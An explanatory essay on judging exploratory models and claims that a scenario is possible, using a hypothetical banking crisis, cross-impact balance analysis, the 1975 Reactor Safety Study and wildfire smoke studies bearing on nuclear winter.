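*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) offered another way to use a model that can't produce a trustworthy forecast. Bankes's ideas came out of a project on the value of intelligence and electronic warfare to the US Army. In what he called consolidative modelling, people put everything they know into one model and use it in place of the real system. In exploratory modelling, they run many versions with different assumptions and see how the conclusions change, without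 treating any single run as the forecast.

Suppose the bank's staff do this for the two policies in the comparative claim. They don't know whether depositors would panic, or how much money lenders would recover from a failed bank. They run all four combinations and count the failures:

| Depositors | Share of loans recovered | Failures with more capital | Failures with a loan limit |
|---|---|---|---|
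| Calm | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Calm | None | 7 | 3 |
| Panicking | 40% | 8 | 11 |
| Panicking | None | 12 | 14 |

The predicted number of failures ranges from 1 to 14, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast. But the loan limit is better than extra capital whenever depositors stay calm, and worse whenever they panic. The recovery rate never changes this ranking, so the staff now know to study depositors first.

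The staff can't conclude from two wins each that the policies are equally good, because they chose the rows themselves and panic may be far more likely than calm. A larger set of runs has the same problem. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) describes how researchers can define a compound experiment and have a computer generate many runs from it, but they still have to justify the step from those runs to a conclusion. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, suggest qualifying a model's validity, as in "valid for exploratory analysis", and checking whether conclusions hold across the uncertain inputs.

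### The evidence that each claim needs

The staff need only search their own knowledge to say that nothing they know rules out the ten failures. They compare the run with banking law, the banks' accounts and the limits of the payment system, and ask people who might know of an obstacle. They should also report whom they asked, because the claim has very little support if the search missed the payment engineers.

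Showing that the week is objectively possible requires showing that real banks and depositors could do everything that happens in the run. The loans in the model must match loans that the banks have made or could make. The payment system must be able to move the money by Friday. Each event must also be possible after the ones before it. For example, a bank that lost all its deposits on Tuesday can't lose them again on Thursday.

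Plausibility requires some reason to think that people really would act this way in realistic conditions. Records of how depositors reacted to similar news would help. But a long chain of plausible steps can still be improbable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With ten such steps it falls to about 0.11.

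The 2% claim needs evidence for the numbers behind it. The staff might estimate a 10% chance that the largest bank fails within ten years and, if it does, a 20% chance that at least nine others fail within a week, allowing for a possible rescue. Multiplying the two gives 2%. Records of large bank failures in many countries could support the 10%, but the 20% rests on very few cases. If it could as easily be 5% or 50%, the result ranges from 0.5% to 5%. Even that range leaves out weeks in which ten banks fail for some other reason.

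For the conditional claim, the staff can drop the 10%, and they can ignore rescues because the claim assumes that the government does nothing. They need data on loans, capital and depositors' behaviour. They also have to say why the largest bank fails, because different causes need different evidence. If fraud ruins it, the other banks may be healthy on Monday, but if house prices collapse, the others have probably lost money on the same kind of loans and will fail sooner.

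The comparative claim can survive large errors in the model as long as they affect both policies equally. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the numbers of failures that would really occur under the two policies, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the model's errors. The difference that the model gives is

$$(t_A + e_A) - (t_B + e_B) = (t_A - t_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Suppose the model gives 11 and 8 when the truth is 5 and 2. Both forecasts are six too high, but the ranking is right. The staff therefore need evidence that whatever they left out matters about equally under both policies. Depositors may be less likely to panic when they know that their bank has more capital. If they are, and the model ignores this, it overstates the failures under the capital requirement and may rank the policies the wrong way round. The staff could check whether withdrawals during past scares were smaller at banks with more capital.

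## Checking that the scenario is possible

The central bank's staff need a positive reason to think that ten banks could fail in a week before they can say so. Philosophers and modellers have proposed several kinds of reason, and each works for some scenarios but not others.

### Deriving a possibility from a theory

The philosopher Bob Fischer argues that we learn what is possible from our theories. On his account, a person is justified in believing that something is possible if she bases that belief on a theory that implies it and is justified in believing the theory. For example, a biologist who claims that cells could have evolved without DNA or RNA is justified if she bases the claim on a well-supported theory that implies it, but not if she just likes the idea.

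This can work well, as it has for the heaviest chemical elements. Nobody has found an element with more than 103 protons in nature, so physicists make these elements in the laboratory, where some last only microseconds. They often predicted an element's properties accurately before anyone had made it. They use the shell model, which Maria Goeppert Mayer helped develop, to predict how stable a nucleus is. In this model, protons and neutrons fill shells inside the nucleus, and a nucleus with complete shells holds together unusually well. The shells are complete at 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 particles, which physicists call magic numbers. Calcium has 20 protons, and its forms with 20 and 28 neutrons both hold together more tightly than the usual formula for nuclei predicts.

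The heaviest element made so far is oganesson, which has 118 protons and a half-life of less than a millisecond. An element with 126 protons could last much longer if 126 protons complete a shell. Nobody has made this element, but the claim that it could exist has support because the same theory fits nuclei that physicists have measured. That support gets weaker further from the measured nuclei. Physicists have confirmed that 126 completes a shell for neutrons but not for protons, and some calculations put the next complete proton shell at 114 or 120. Physicists could therefore be right that a longer-lived element is possible but wrong about which one.

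Tan finds Fischer's account promising and thinks it covers many optimality models in biology, which have to fit well-confirmed principles of natural selection. But sometimes a model makes people revise what they thought possible. Arrow and Debreu's proof about competitive economies showed that something earlier theory had taken to be impossible was at least mathematically possible. An economist who derived her beliefs from the earlier theory would have rejected the result. Fischer could reply that the proof was itself a new theory. Tan doubts this, because Fischer takes a theory to be a collection of models, and Arrow and Debreu had only one.

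The account is even less helpful for autonomous models such as Schelling's, because no established theory implies that their targets are possible. Only part of the bank model rests on established theory. The staff can derive from accounting rules that a bank is insolvent once its losses exceed its capital, but they have no equally established theory for deriving how many depositors will panic.

### Imagining within the laws of nature

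Often a theory limits what people can sensibly imagine without directly implying that a scenario is possible. The philosopher Michela Massimi bases an account of exploratory models on these limits. In her account, people can physically conceive of something if what they imagine fits what they know and is consistent with the laws of nature known to them. She thinks that conceiving of something this way can justify a claim about what is possible.

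One of her examples is the search for supersymmetric particles, which are hypothetical, undetected partners of the known particles. Physicists choose values for 19 parameters, such as masses, and require each set of values to satisfy certain physical constraints. The sets contradict each other, so at most one can be right about the actual world, but each describes a way the particles could exist. Together they give physicists a range of possibilities to look for.

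Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff examine this account in a chapter of *Modeling the Possible*, a 2025 collection from Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues. They think Massimi has to amend her definition if she wants it to be a guide to objective possibility, because it mentions only the laws a person knows. A physicist in 1800 could have conceived of a faster-than-light ship without breaking any law she knew, because nobody had discovered relativity. The ship was possible for all she knew, but she would have been wrong to conclude that anyone could build it.

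Massimi also describes a looser use of laws, in which they guide an analogy. James Clerk Maxwell pictured the medium that carries electric and magnetic effects as full of tiny vortices. He used Faraday's law of electromagnetic induction and Helmholtz's equations for moving fluids to arrive at equations for how charges and currents produce fields. Massimi says that the model gave Maxwell knowledge of what could cause induction. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff can't see quite how the model is supposed to justify that conclusion, because it isn't clear which similarities between a fluid and a field would support it. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations, which they had tested in experiments. So the case is better evidence that analogies help people find good theories than that analogies show what is possible.

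Neither method is much use in economics, which has few laws, if any. Even in the physical sciences, people may understand one part of an event much better than another. Climate scientists know how warmer air and seas add energy and moisture to a storm, but know much less about how climate change affects the circulation patterns that bring the storm to a particular place. Some therefore build what they call storylines, taking the weather pattern as given and using a model to work out how warming could have made the event worse. Chan and colleagues studied the British drought of 2010–2012 with eight storylines. In one, they reduced the rainfall in the months before the drought to see how much worse it would have been.

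The bank's staff could do the same by assuming that depositors panic and deriving the losses that follow. Dividing the work this way would be sensible, but it would provide no evidence that such a panic is possible. The climate scientists are in a better position because their drought happened, which shows that the weather pattern was possible.

### Credible worlds

When there is no theory to use, people tend to judge a model by whether it seems believable. Sugden defended this for models that describe what he called credible worlds, and Grüne-Yanoff developed Sugden's comparison with realistic novels. A novelist leaves gaps, which a reader fills in as she imagines the story. She finds the result credible if it is detailed enough and consistent, and if the characters act as people with their wishes and circumstances plausibly would.

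Imagination can be a good guide to everyday events. The philosopher Timothy Williamson describes a rock that slides down a slope until a bush stops it. If we imagine the slope without the bush, we see the rock slide into the lake below and can conclude that it could have ended up there. We are probably right, because most of us have seen many things slide downhill.

But Sjölin Wirling objects that a credible story can describe something impossible. Her example, which Tan quotes, is Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, a story about people who can see the future. For them to do so, a future event would have to cause what they see now, and such backwards causation may well be impossible. Yet the story is coherent, and nothing in it draws attention to the problem. If a model is credible in the same sense as a story, a credible model can also describe an impossible system.

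One reply is that only competent judges count. An economist who finds a model market credible has studied real markets, so her opinion is better evidence than a novel-reader's. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff think this reply changes the account, because the evidence then comes from what the judge knows and the model's credibility adds none. Anyone who relies on the judgement has to say what knowledge it requires and whether the judge has it. The philosopher Uskali Mäki suggests that part of this knowledge is about what something has to be like to count as a market. For instance, if nobody in a model can refuse a trade, an economist could reject it as a model of a market without collecting any data.

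Expert review works only if somebody has the relevant knowledge, and people often build exploratory models because a field doesn't have much of it yet. A retired general may be an excellent judge of whether an army could move two divisions in a week, but she has no experience of a government that has lost ten cities. She may find a story about that government credible only because it is well written.

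### Shown to be possible, or merely not refuted

Sometimes people can say only that nothing they know rules a scenario out. The philosopher Gregor Betz worked out a stricter way of reporting such cases for climate projections, which Joe Roussos describes in Knuuttila and colleagues' collection. Betz sorts claims about what could happen into three groups:

- **Verified possibilities:** somebody has shown that the claim is consistent with background knowledge.
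- **Verified impossibilities:** somebody has shown that it is inconsistent with background knowledge.
- **Possibilistic hypotheses:** somebody has stated the claim, but nobody has shown either of these things.

The bank staff's assumption about withdrawals by phone starts as a possibilistic hypothesis. It becomes a verified impossibility if the payment engineer finds a limit that would prevent such withdrawals. If she finds that the system could process them, and the staff find nothing else that conflicts with the assumption, they can classify it as a verified possibility. Until somebody checks, they should report it as a hypothesis, because if they leave it out, the minister won't hear about a danger that nobody has ruled out.

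A scenario can be consistent with background knowledge and still be objectively impossible, since that knowledge may be incomplete, as it was for the physicist in 1800. But the test requires someone to compare the scenario with that knowledge, and a critic can check the comparison.

Betz argues that a climate simulation can't verify that its result is possible, because climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as simplified clouds. He also thinks that a simulation can't refute a hypothesis, because the available evidence doesn't single out one correct model. He would use climate models mainly to suggest new hypotheses, and would like scientists to build more varied models instead of trying to make the models' results agree.

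If this is right, hardly any simulation could verify a possibility, because nearly every model simplifies something. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposes a less strict standard called real possibility. A result is a real possibility if nothing known excludes it, and if laws and mechanisms like the actual ones would produce it in circumstances like the actual ones. A model can meet this standard despite many false details, as long as it captures the basic way the system works. This seems closer to what a planner needs, but people can disagree about which details are basic. For example, our bank model leaves out emergency lending, which a central banker might consider the most important part of the system.

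Scientists also can't treat the results of their existing models as the limits of what is possible. The climate scientist David Stainforth and his colleagues reported a set of models in which the change in average rainfall around the Mediterranean ranges from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. They argued that such a range is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because the models share many biases and nobody has explored all the ways to build one. A 30% fall is therefore still a hypothesis to check, even though no model in the set produced it.

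### Do the assumptions fit together?

Assumptions that are each possible on their own can be impossible in combination. A country can have calm depositors, and it can have a government that rescues failing banks, but the government would have little reason to rescue banks if depositors were calm. People can often spot this kind of conflict among three assumptions by thinking about it, but with ten or fifteen they can't keep track of all the ways the assumptions affect one another.

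Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method for this in 2006, called cross-impact balance analysis. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way to find possible stable futures in systems with many interdependent variables. It has five steps:

1. List the factors that matter in the scenario.
2. Give each factor a small number of states that it could be in.
3. For every state, judge how strongly it promotes or inhibits each state of every other factor. Analysts usually use a scale from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes).
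4. Choose one state for each factor. For every state of every factor, chosen or not, add up the influences that it receives from the chosen states of the other factors.
5. Compare the totals. The combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one.

The judgements in the third step can come from published research, interviews with experts or the analysts' own estimates. The fifth step is the same test game theorists use for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice.

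Suppose the bank's staff choose three factors. Depositors are calm or panicking, banks lend to each other or hoard cash, and the government stands back or rescues failing banks. The staff agree on the following judgements, where each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Calm | Panicking | Lend | Hoard | Stand back | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
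| **Panicking** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Lend** | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Hoard** | −2 | +2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Stand back** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Rescue** | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 | | |

The +3 in the bottom row, for example, means that the staff expect a rescue to calm depositors strongly.

In one combination, depositors panic, banks hoard and the government does not intervene. Panic scores +3, with +2 from the hoarding and +1 from the government's inaction. Calm scores −3 (−2 and −1), so panic is the better-supported state. Hoarding also outscores lending by +3 to −3. But inaction scores −3, with −2 from the panic and −1 from the hoarding, while a rescue scores +3 (+2 and +1). The combination fails because the government's state has less support than the alternative.

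In this matrix the two states of a factor always have opposite totals, so a chosen state passes if its own total isn't negative. The eight combinations come out like this:

| Depositors | Banks | Government | Depositors' total | Banks' total | Government's total | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Lend | Stand back | +1 | +1 | +3 | Yes |
| Calm | Lend | Rescue | +5 | +3 | −3 | No |
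| Calm | Hoard | Stand back | −3 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Calm | Hoard | Rescue | +1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Panicking | Lend | Stand back | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Panicking | Lend | Rescue | −5 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Panicking | Hoard | Stand back | +3 | +3 | −3 | No |
| Panicking | Hoard | Rescue | −1 | +1 | +3 | No |

Only the quiet combination in the first row passes, but a panic is still possible because the test only finds combinations that could last. Suppose we start again with panic, hoarding and no rescue, and change one badly supported state at a time. The government steps in, the depositors calm down, the banks start lending again, and the government withdraws. Each combination along the way fails the test, but together they describe an ordinary banking crisis. Ten banks can fail in a week under conditions that don't last, so the staff shouldn't use the test to rule out such a week. The test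 would be more useful for a scenario about the banking system over the next twenty years.

One expert's opinion about one influence can also decide whether a scenario passes. If the staff decide that a rescue calms depositors only slightly, and change the influence from +3 to +1 (and from −3 to −1 for panic), panic in the last row gets +2 from the hoarding and −1 from the rescue, for a total of +1. The last row then passes too, which means the country can get stuck in a panic that the rescue doesn't end. The staff may also believe that a rescue calms people only if banks are still lending, but they can't enter this directly because the matrix records one influence at a time.

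With a larger matrix, the test removes most combinations. *CIB Analysis*, a step-by-step guide to Weimer-Jehle's method, uses an imaginary country called Somewhereland, which has six factors with two or three states each. Only ten of the 486 possible combinations pass. One that fails sounds fairly coherent. It has a pro-growth government, a cooperative foreign policy, a dynamic economy, social peace, values based on merit, and a balanced distribution of wealth. It fails only on the last factor, because the judgements in the matrix support a different distribution of wealth under those conditions.

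### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

The best-known application of the method is to a set of scenarios that many climate researchers had already used. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published them in 2000 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report sets out four storylines about how the world's population, economy and technology might develop, which six modelling teams turned into 40 numerical scenarios. The panel described all 40 as equally valid and assigned them no probabilities.

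Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance analysis to score the four storylines for internal consistency and compare them with a very large number of other combinations of the same kinds of assumptions. They found that the four differed widely in consistency and that the panel's set underrepresented storylines in which development is highly carbon-intensive.

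The second finding is probably the more important one for people who used the scenarios. A low score may only show that the experts behind the matrix disagreed with the people who wrote the storyline. But a planner who prepares for every scenario in a set can still be unprepared for one that nobody wrote, and here the missing scenarios had high emissions. Experts usually write the storylines that occur to them, whereas a computer can go through every combination, so the test is useful for finding neglected scenarios as well as rejecting bad ones.

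Kemp-Benedict (2012) commented on the study in *Telling better stories* and concluded that the method should be useful for constructing the next round of climate scenarios. Researchers did use it for that round. They interviewed experts about 13 factors, ranked about 1.5 million combinations by consistency, and studied the thousand most consistent. A high rank means only that a combination agrees with the experts' judgements. If all the experts share a mistaken belief about how governments react to a crisis, the ranking will reflect it.

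### Why a detailed story is easier to believe

People who check whether a scenario is possible usually want more detail. A payment engineer who is told only that ten banks could fail in a week has nothing to examine, so she needs an hour-by-hour account that includes a claim about withdrawals she can test. If the account passes her checks, that is good evidence that the outcome is possible.

The same detail makes the story less probable. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

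$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. Adding $B$ to a story can leave its probability the same or lower it, but can never raise it.

Suppose someone describes how the first commercial fusion station will open by 2045. A particular company raises the money, its magnets work, a particular town approves the site, and so on for ten steps. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

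There is about a 65% chance that something in the story will go differently. But a reader who checks the steps one by one will agree with each of them, and may well conclude that the story will probably come true.

Detail makes a story more believable because it supplies causes. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's event happens whenever the second group's scenario does. An invasion is a good reason for a break in relations, and the forecasters who read about it did not have to think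 of a reason themselves.

Added detail is a problem for anyone who uses credibility as evidence. On Grüne-Yanoff's account, a model world needs enough detail to be credible, so a writer can make her scenario more credible by adding to it. That may be reasonable if she claims only that the outcome is possible. If she claims that it is likely, the added details mislead her readers, who grow more confident as the scenario becomes less probable.

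### Many routes to the same outcome

The 35% is the chance of one particular story, and most people who ask about fusion don't care which town approves the site. They want to know whether a station will open by 2045. Another company could build it, or a government could, or the same company could build it in a different town. To find the chance that a station opens, we have to add up the chances of all the routes that lead there:

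$$P(\text{outcome}) = P(\text{route}_1) + P(\text{route}_2) + \dots$$

We can add the probabilities of different routes to an outcome if no two of the routes can both happen. Suppose the original story has a 35% chance, some other company has a 15% chance of opening the first station by 2045, and a government has a 10% chance. Only one station can be the first, so these add up to 60%, which still leaves out the versions in which the original company succeeds in some other way. It is also a mistake to reject the outcome because the detailed story is improbable, since dividing one route into enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely.

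She could also make the story look too unlikely by forgetting that its steps affect each other. Suppose the magnets have a 50% chance of working, and the company has a 50% chance of raising the money. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if investors are much keener once the magnets work, and the chance of raising the money is then 90%, the chance of both is 45%.

The reply that there are many routes has limits of its own. The forecaster can add up each company's chance of opening the first station by 2045, but not its chance of opening any station by then, because several companies might succeed and she would count those futures more than once. Routes can also share a step. If every design needs a wall material that can survive years of radiation, and there is only a 30% chance that anyone will develop one in time, the chance of a station can't be more than 30%, however many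 companies are trying. And if the forecaster says there must be many other routes without describing any, a critic can fairly ask for a few and check whether they are really different.

One route is enough to show that something is possible, so the number of routes matters much less for that claim. If the staff can show that real banks and depositors could do everything that one version of the week requires of them, then the week is possible, even if that version is extremely unlikely. It would be harder for the finance minister to show that the week can't happen, because finding a mistake in the staff's version rules out only one route.

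## Testing the parts and studying similar systems

Nobody has measured a week in which ten banks fail, so the central bank's staff lack the measurements they need to say how often one would happen or how much damage it would do. But they can measure its parts, such as how fast the payment system moves money, and they can study panics at other countries' banks. Engineers and climate scientists have used both approaches on much larger disasters.

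### An accident that had never happened

By 1975 about fifty commercial nuclear reactors were running in the United States, and none had melted its fuel. A melted core can release a lot of radioactive material, so people wanted to know how likely a meltdown was. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear power, had tried to answer a similar question in 1957 by polling experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the accident the commission considered could have killed 3,400 people, and that the poll put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

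The operating record couldn't settle the matter either. The reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that only rules out very dangerous reactors. Even if each had a 1% chance of melting every year, the chance of 200 clean years would be

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The commission therefore asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study that would build up the answer from parts. About 60 people worked on it for three years. By the end, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was its sponsor, and the report is known as the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

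Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. The first, the event tree, starts with one failure and works forward. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, for example, the tree branches on whether the emergency cooling works, and again on whether the containment building holds in the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds up the results for the paths that end in a melted core.

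To do this she needs to know how often the emergency cooling fails, and she may have no record of it ever failing. A fault tree starts with that failure and works backward to smaller ones that could cause it. Where any one of several failures would be enough, she joins them with an "or" and, if they are rare, adds their probabilities. Where several have to happen together, she joins them with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities, if they are independent. She keeps breaking failures down until she reaches ones that people have records of, such as pumps that won't start, valves that stick and operators who press the wrong button.

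The team added up all the paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 each year for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations. They estimated a 1 in 100 million chance per reactor-year of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people within a short time. They thought such probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

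### Failures that share a cause

It is easy to get a fault tree badly wrong by multiplying the probabilities of failures that aren't independent. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Each pump fails once in every 1,000 demands, meaning the occasions when somebody needs it to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands:

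$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who fitted the same wrong part twice. These shared failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, happen at a rate of

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

The other failures still coincide now and then, but less than once in a million demands, so they hardly change the total. The pumps fail together about fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested. (It is a coincidence that this matches the team's figure for a core melt.)

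A third identical pump in the same room would barely help if the flood disables all three, because the cooling would still fail about once in 20,000 demands. Assuming that the pumps fail independently would give a rate of only once in a billion. A different kind of pump in another building would help much more.

An analyst who tests the pumps one at a time can measure the 1 in 1,000 accurately but learn nothing about the 5%. To observe shared failures directly, she would have to start both pumps at once tens of thousands of times. In practice, she has to collect records from many plants or inspect the building for things the pumps have in common.

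### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the study's calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC's own historian describes the outcome in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The Lewis report of 1978 praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and it criticised the executive summary for "soothing tones" that hid how uncertain the probabilities were. According to that summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The NRC disavowed the summary and told its staff to use the method with caution.

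Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had listed small losses of coolant and operator error among the important contributors to the risk of a melt. Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC gradually took up the method again.

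The accident supports the team's list of causes better than it supports their estimate of how often cores melt. If a core melt has a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor-year, fifty reactors had only about a 1% chance of producing one within four years. That is evidence against the estimate, but weaker than it looks, because the period was chosen after the accident. The estimate fits better over a longer period. A hundred reactors running for fifty years would have a 22% chance of at least one melt, and American commercial plants have had only this one since the study came out. But a single melt in that time would be even less surprising if the true rate were four times higher, so we can't tell from the record which rate is right.

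The 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan resembled the example of the two pumps, on a much larger scale. A tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down. If the meltdowns had been independent, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance per year, all three would be expected in the same year about once in eight trillion years. Rasmussen's team studied American plants, so Fukushima doesn't directly test their figure, but it shows how much a shared cause can matter.

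A fault tree can also be wrong because nobody thought of a branch. Suppose the operators in our example mistakenly switch off both pumps once in every 100 demands. The cooling then fails about 200 times as often as it would from the pumps' shared failures alone, and better data on pumps wouldn't reveal the missing branch.

Rasmussen's team admitted that they couldn't prove they had covered every accident, but they had a physical argument that they had covered the important ones. A large release requires melted fuel, and fuel melts only if it loses cooling or produces more heat than the cooling can remove. A critic who suspects that something is missing can therefore look for new ways to cause either condition. It is much easier to list the ways a system can fail when every serious failure requires one of a few known conditions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues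 (2026) doubt that anyone can make such a list for frontier AI systems.

By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing risk assessment as important for licensing, new reactor designs and deciding what to inspect. These uses mostly require comparing parts of a plant, such as to decide which valve deserves attention first, and the comparison can be right even if the estimate of total risk is far off.

### Learning from similar things

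Some of the study's inputs came from events that didn't involve reactors. To estimate how quickly people would leave an area after a radiation release, the team used records of evacuations from other kinds of accident, such as chemical leaks, and assumed that people would respond in roughly the same way.

The philosopher Sónia Roca-Royes has an account of why this kind of reasoning can work. *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Sjölin Wirling, 2022) illustrates it with a young horse called Joey. A buyer wants to know whether Joey could jump a 1.3-metre fence with a rider, which he has never done. She knows that Clover and Milton, horses of the same breed and size, have jumped fences that high. Whatever has happened is possible, so such a jump was possible for them. With enough examples, she can generalise to horses of that breed and size and conclude that Joey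 could do it too.

Roca-Royes calls Clover and Milton epistemic counterparts of Joey, meaning they are similar to him in the ways that matter for the question. A different question can need different counterparts. Clover, a mare, has had a foal, but this is no reason to think that Joey, a stallion, could have one.

The account answers the reliability challenge for claims like this one. We know about Clover because people saw her jump, and we know from long experience that horses of the same breed and size have similar abilities. But the account doesn't support claims that go far beyond what people have seen. If the buyer asks about a 2.55-metre fence and knows of no similar horse that has cleared one, she should say that she doesn't know whether Joey could. Scientists are in the same position when they ask whether a new virus could spread through a population and no similar virus has ever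 done so.

Sjölin Wirling proposes that scientists can build a counterpart when they can't find one. They build a model of the population, choose the features that affect how the infection spreads, and compare those features with what they know about the real people. If the infection spreads in the model, and the model is similar enough to the population in the relevant ways, they can conclude that it could spread in reality. They can also adjust the model to make it more similar, which the buyer can't do with Clover.

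One of her examples is a physical scale model of San Francisco Bay. If engineers want to know whether a plan for storing fresh water could disturb the bay's ecosystem, the model has to match the real bay in salinity, tides and river flows, but not necessarily in surface tension. She concedes that it can be hard to tell which features are relevant when data and theory are scarce.

That concession matters more for a computer model than for a horse. Clover's jump is good evidence partly because Clover has a horse's heart, tendons and nerves, and the buyer doesn't need to know which of them limit how high a horse can jump. The scale model of the bay contains real water, which behaves in ways its builders didn't have to work out. A computer simulation of an epidemic contains only what somebody wrote into it. If real people stop going to work when they hear about the virus, but the modeller didn't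 think of that, her simulated people will keep going to work.

Sjölin Wirling's account therefore works best when people have already checked the model's features against the real target or similar systems. Her targets are also actual things, such as a living population or a real bay. Her account doesn't include a way to judge Schelling's city if we assume that the city never existed.

### Smoke from the Canadian wildfires

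Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the planet for years. Scientists first warned of it in the 1980s. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the science at the request of the US Congress. It describes a chain of causes in which nuclear explosions start fires, the fires produce soot, the soot rises and spreads around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, and harvests fail. Each link adds to the uncertainty about the outcome.

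How long the soot stays in the air depends heavily on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most smoke out within about a week. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 7 to 20 km up depending on the latitude, there is almost no rain, and smoke can last for years. Modellers had predicted that smoke near the bottom of the stratosphere would rise much higher. Black carbon, the dark material in soot, absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it.

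On 12 August 2017, wildfires in western Canada produced a storm cloud that carried smoke into the stratosphere. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, compared a climate model with satellite measurements of the smoke. Their best estimate was that the fires put about 300,000 tonnes of smoke at a height of 12 to 13 km, of which 2% was black carbon and nearly all the rest was organic material. The smoke rose to 23 km within two months, and satellites could still detect it after eight months.

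The match between model and satellites is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yu and colleagues chose the 2% partly to fit the observations. In their simulations, smoke with 1% black carbon climbed to only 18 km, smoke with 5% reached 25 km, and smoke with 2% rose at about the observed rate. Almost any model would match one measurement if its users could choose a number freely. Yu and colleagues were not completely free to choose, because researchers had measured a similar fraction in smoke from another wildfire in 2013. If the simulated smoke had reached 23 km only with 40% black carbon, that would have been a good reason to doubt the model.

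They also ran the model without heating by black carbon. In that run, winds quickly carried the smoke towards the poles and out of the stratosphere, and too little reached lower latitudes. This supports the heating mechanism, whatever the exact percentage.

The model was less accurate about how long the smoke would last. Without chemical reactions, it gave the smoke a lifetime (the time for the amount to fall to about 37% of its starting value) of about 250 days, but the observed lifetime was about 150 days. After 300 days, 30% of the smoke would be left with the modeled lifetime, but only 14% with the observed one. Yu and colleagues attributed the difference to reactions that destroy organic material. They added a simplified reaction to the model and chose its rate to match the satellite data, so the model's later agreement with the observed lifetime can't count as a second success.

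The smoke disappeared faster than the standard model predicted, but its organic part lasted much longer than most earlier nuclear winter studies had assumed. Those studies left out organic smoke because they expected sunlight and chemical reactions to destroy it quickly. Smoke from a burning city might contain much more black carbon, which these reactions don't destroy directly, so the 150-day figure can't simply be applied to a nuclear war.

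Larger fires in Australia in 2019–20 provided another test. Their smoke rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and a model that treated the smoke as about 2.5% black carbon reproduced the rise. The National Academies also used these fires to estimate that 28% of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from three satellite-based estimates of the smoke in the stratosphere, which ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 million tonnes.

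### What the wildfires didn't test

All these observations begin with smoke that is already rising. They support the claim that if soot reaches the lower stratosphere, sunlight will lift it higher and it will stay there for months. A forecast of nuclear winter also requires an estimate of how much soot burning cities would send that high, and forest fires provide little evidence about that.

The first difficulty is fuel, because researchers have mapped forests and grassland much better than the burnable contents of cities, such as furniture, plastics, cars and roofing. Records of old city fires may not help much, because building materials and fire safety standards have changed.

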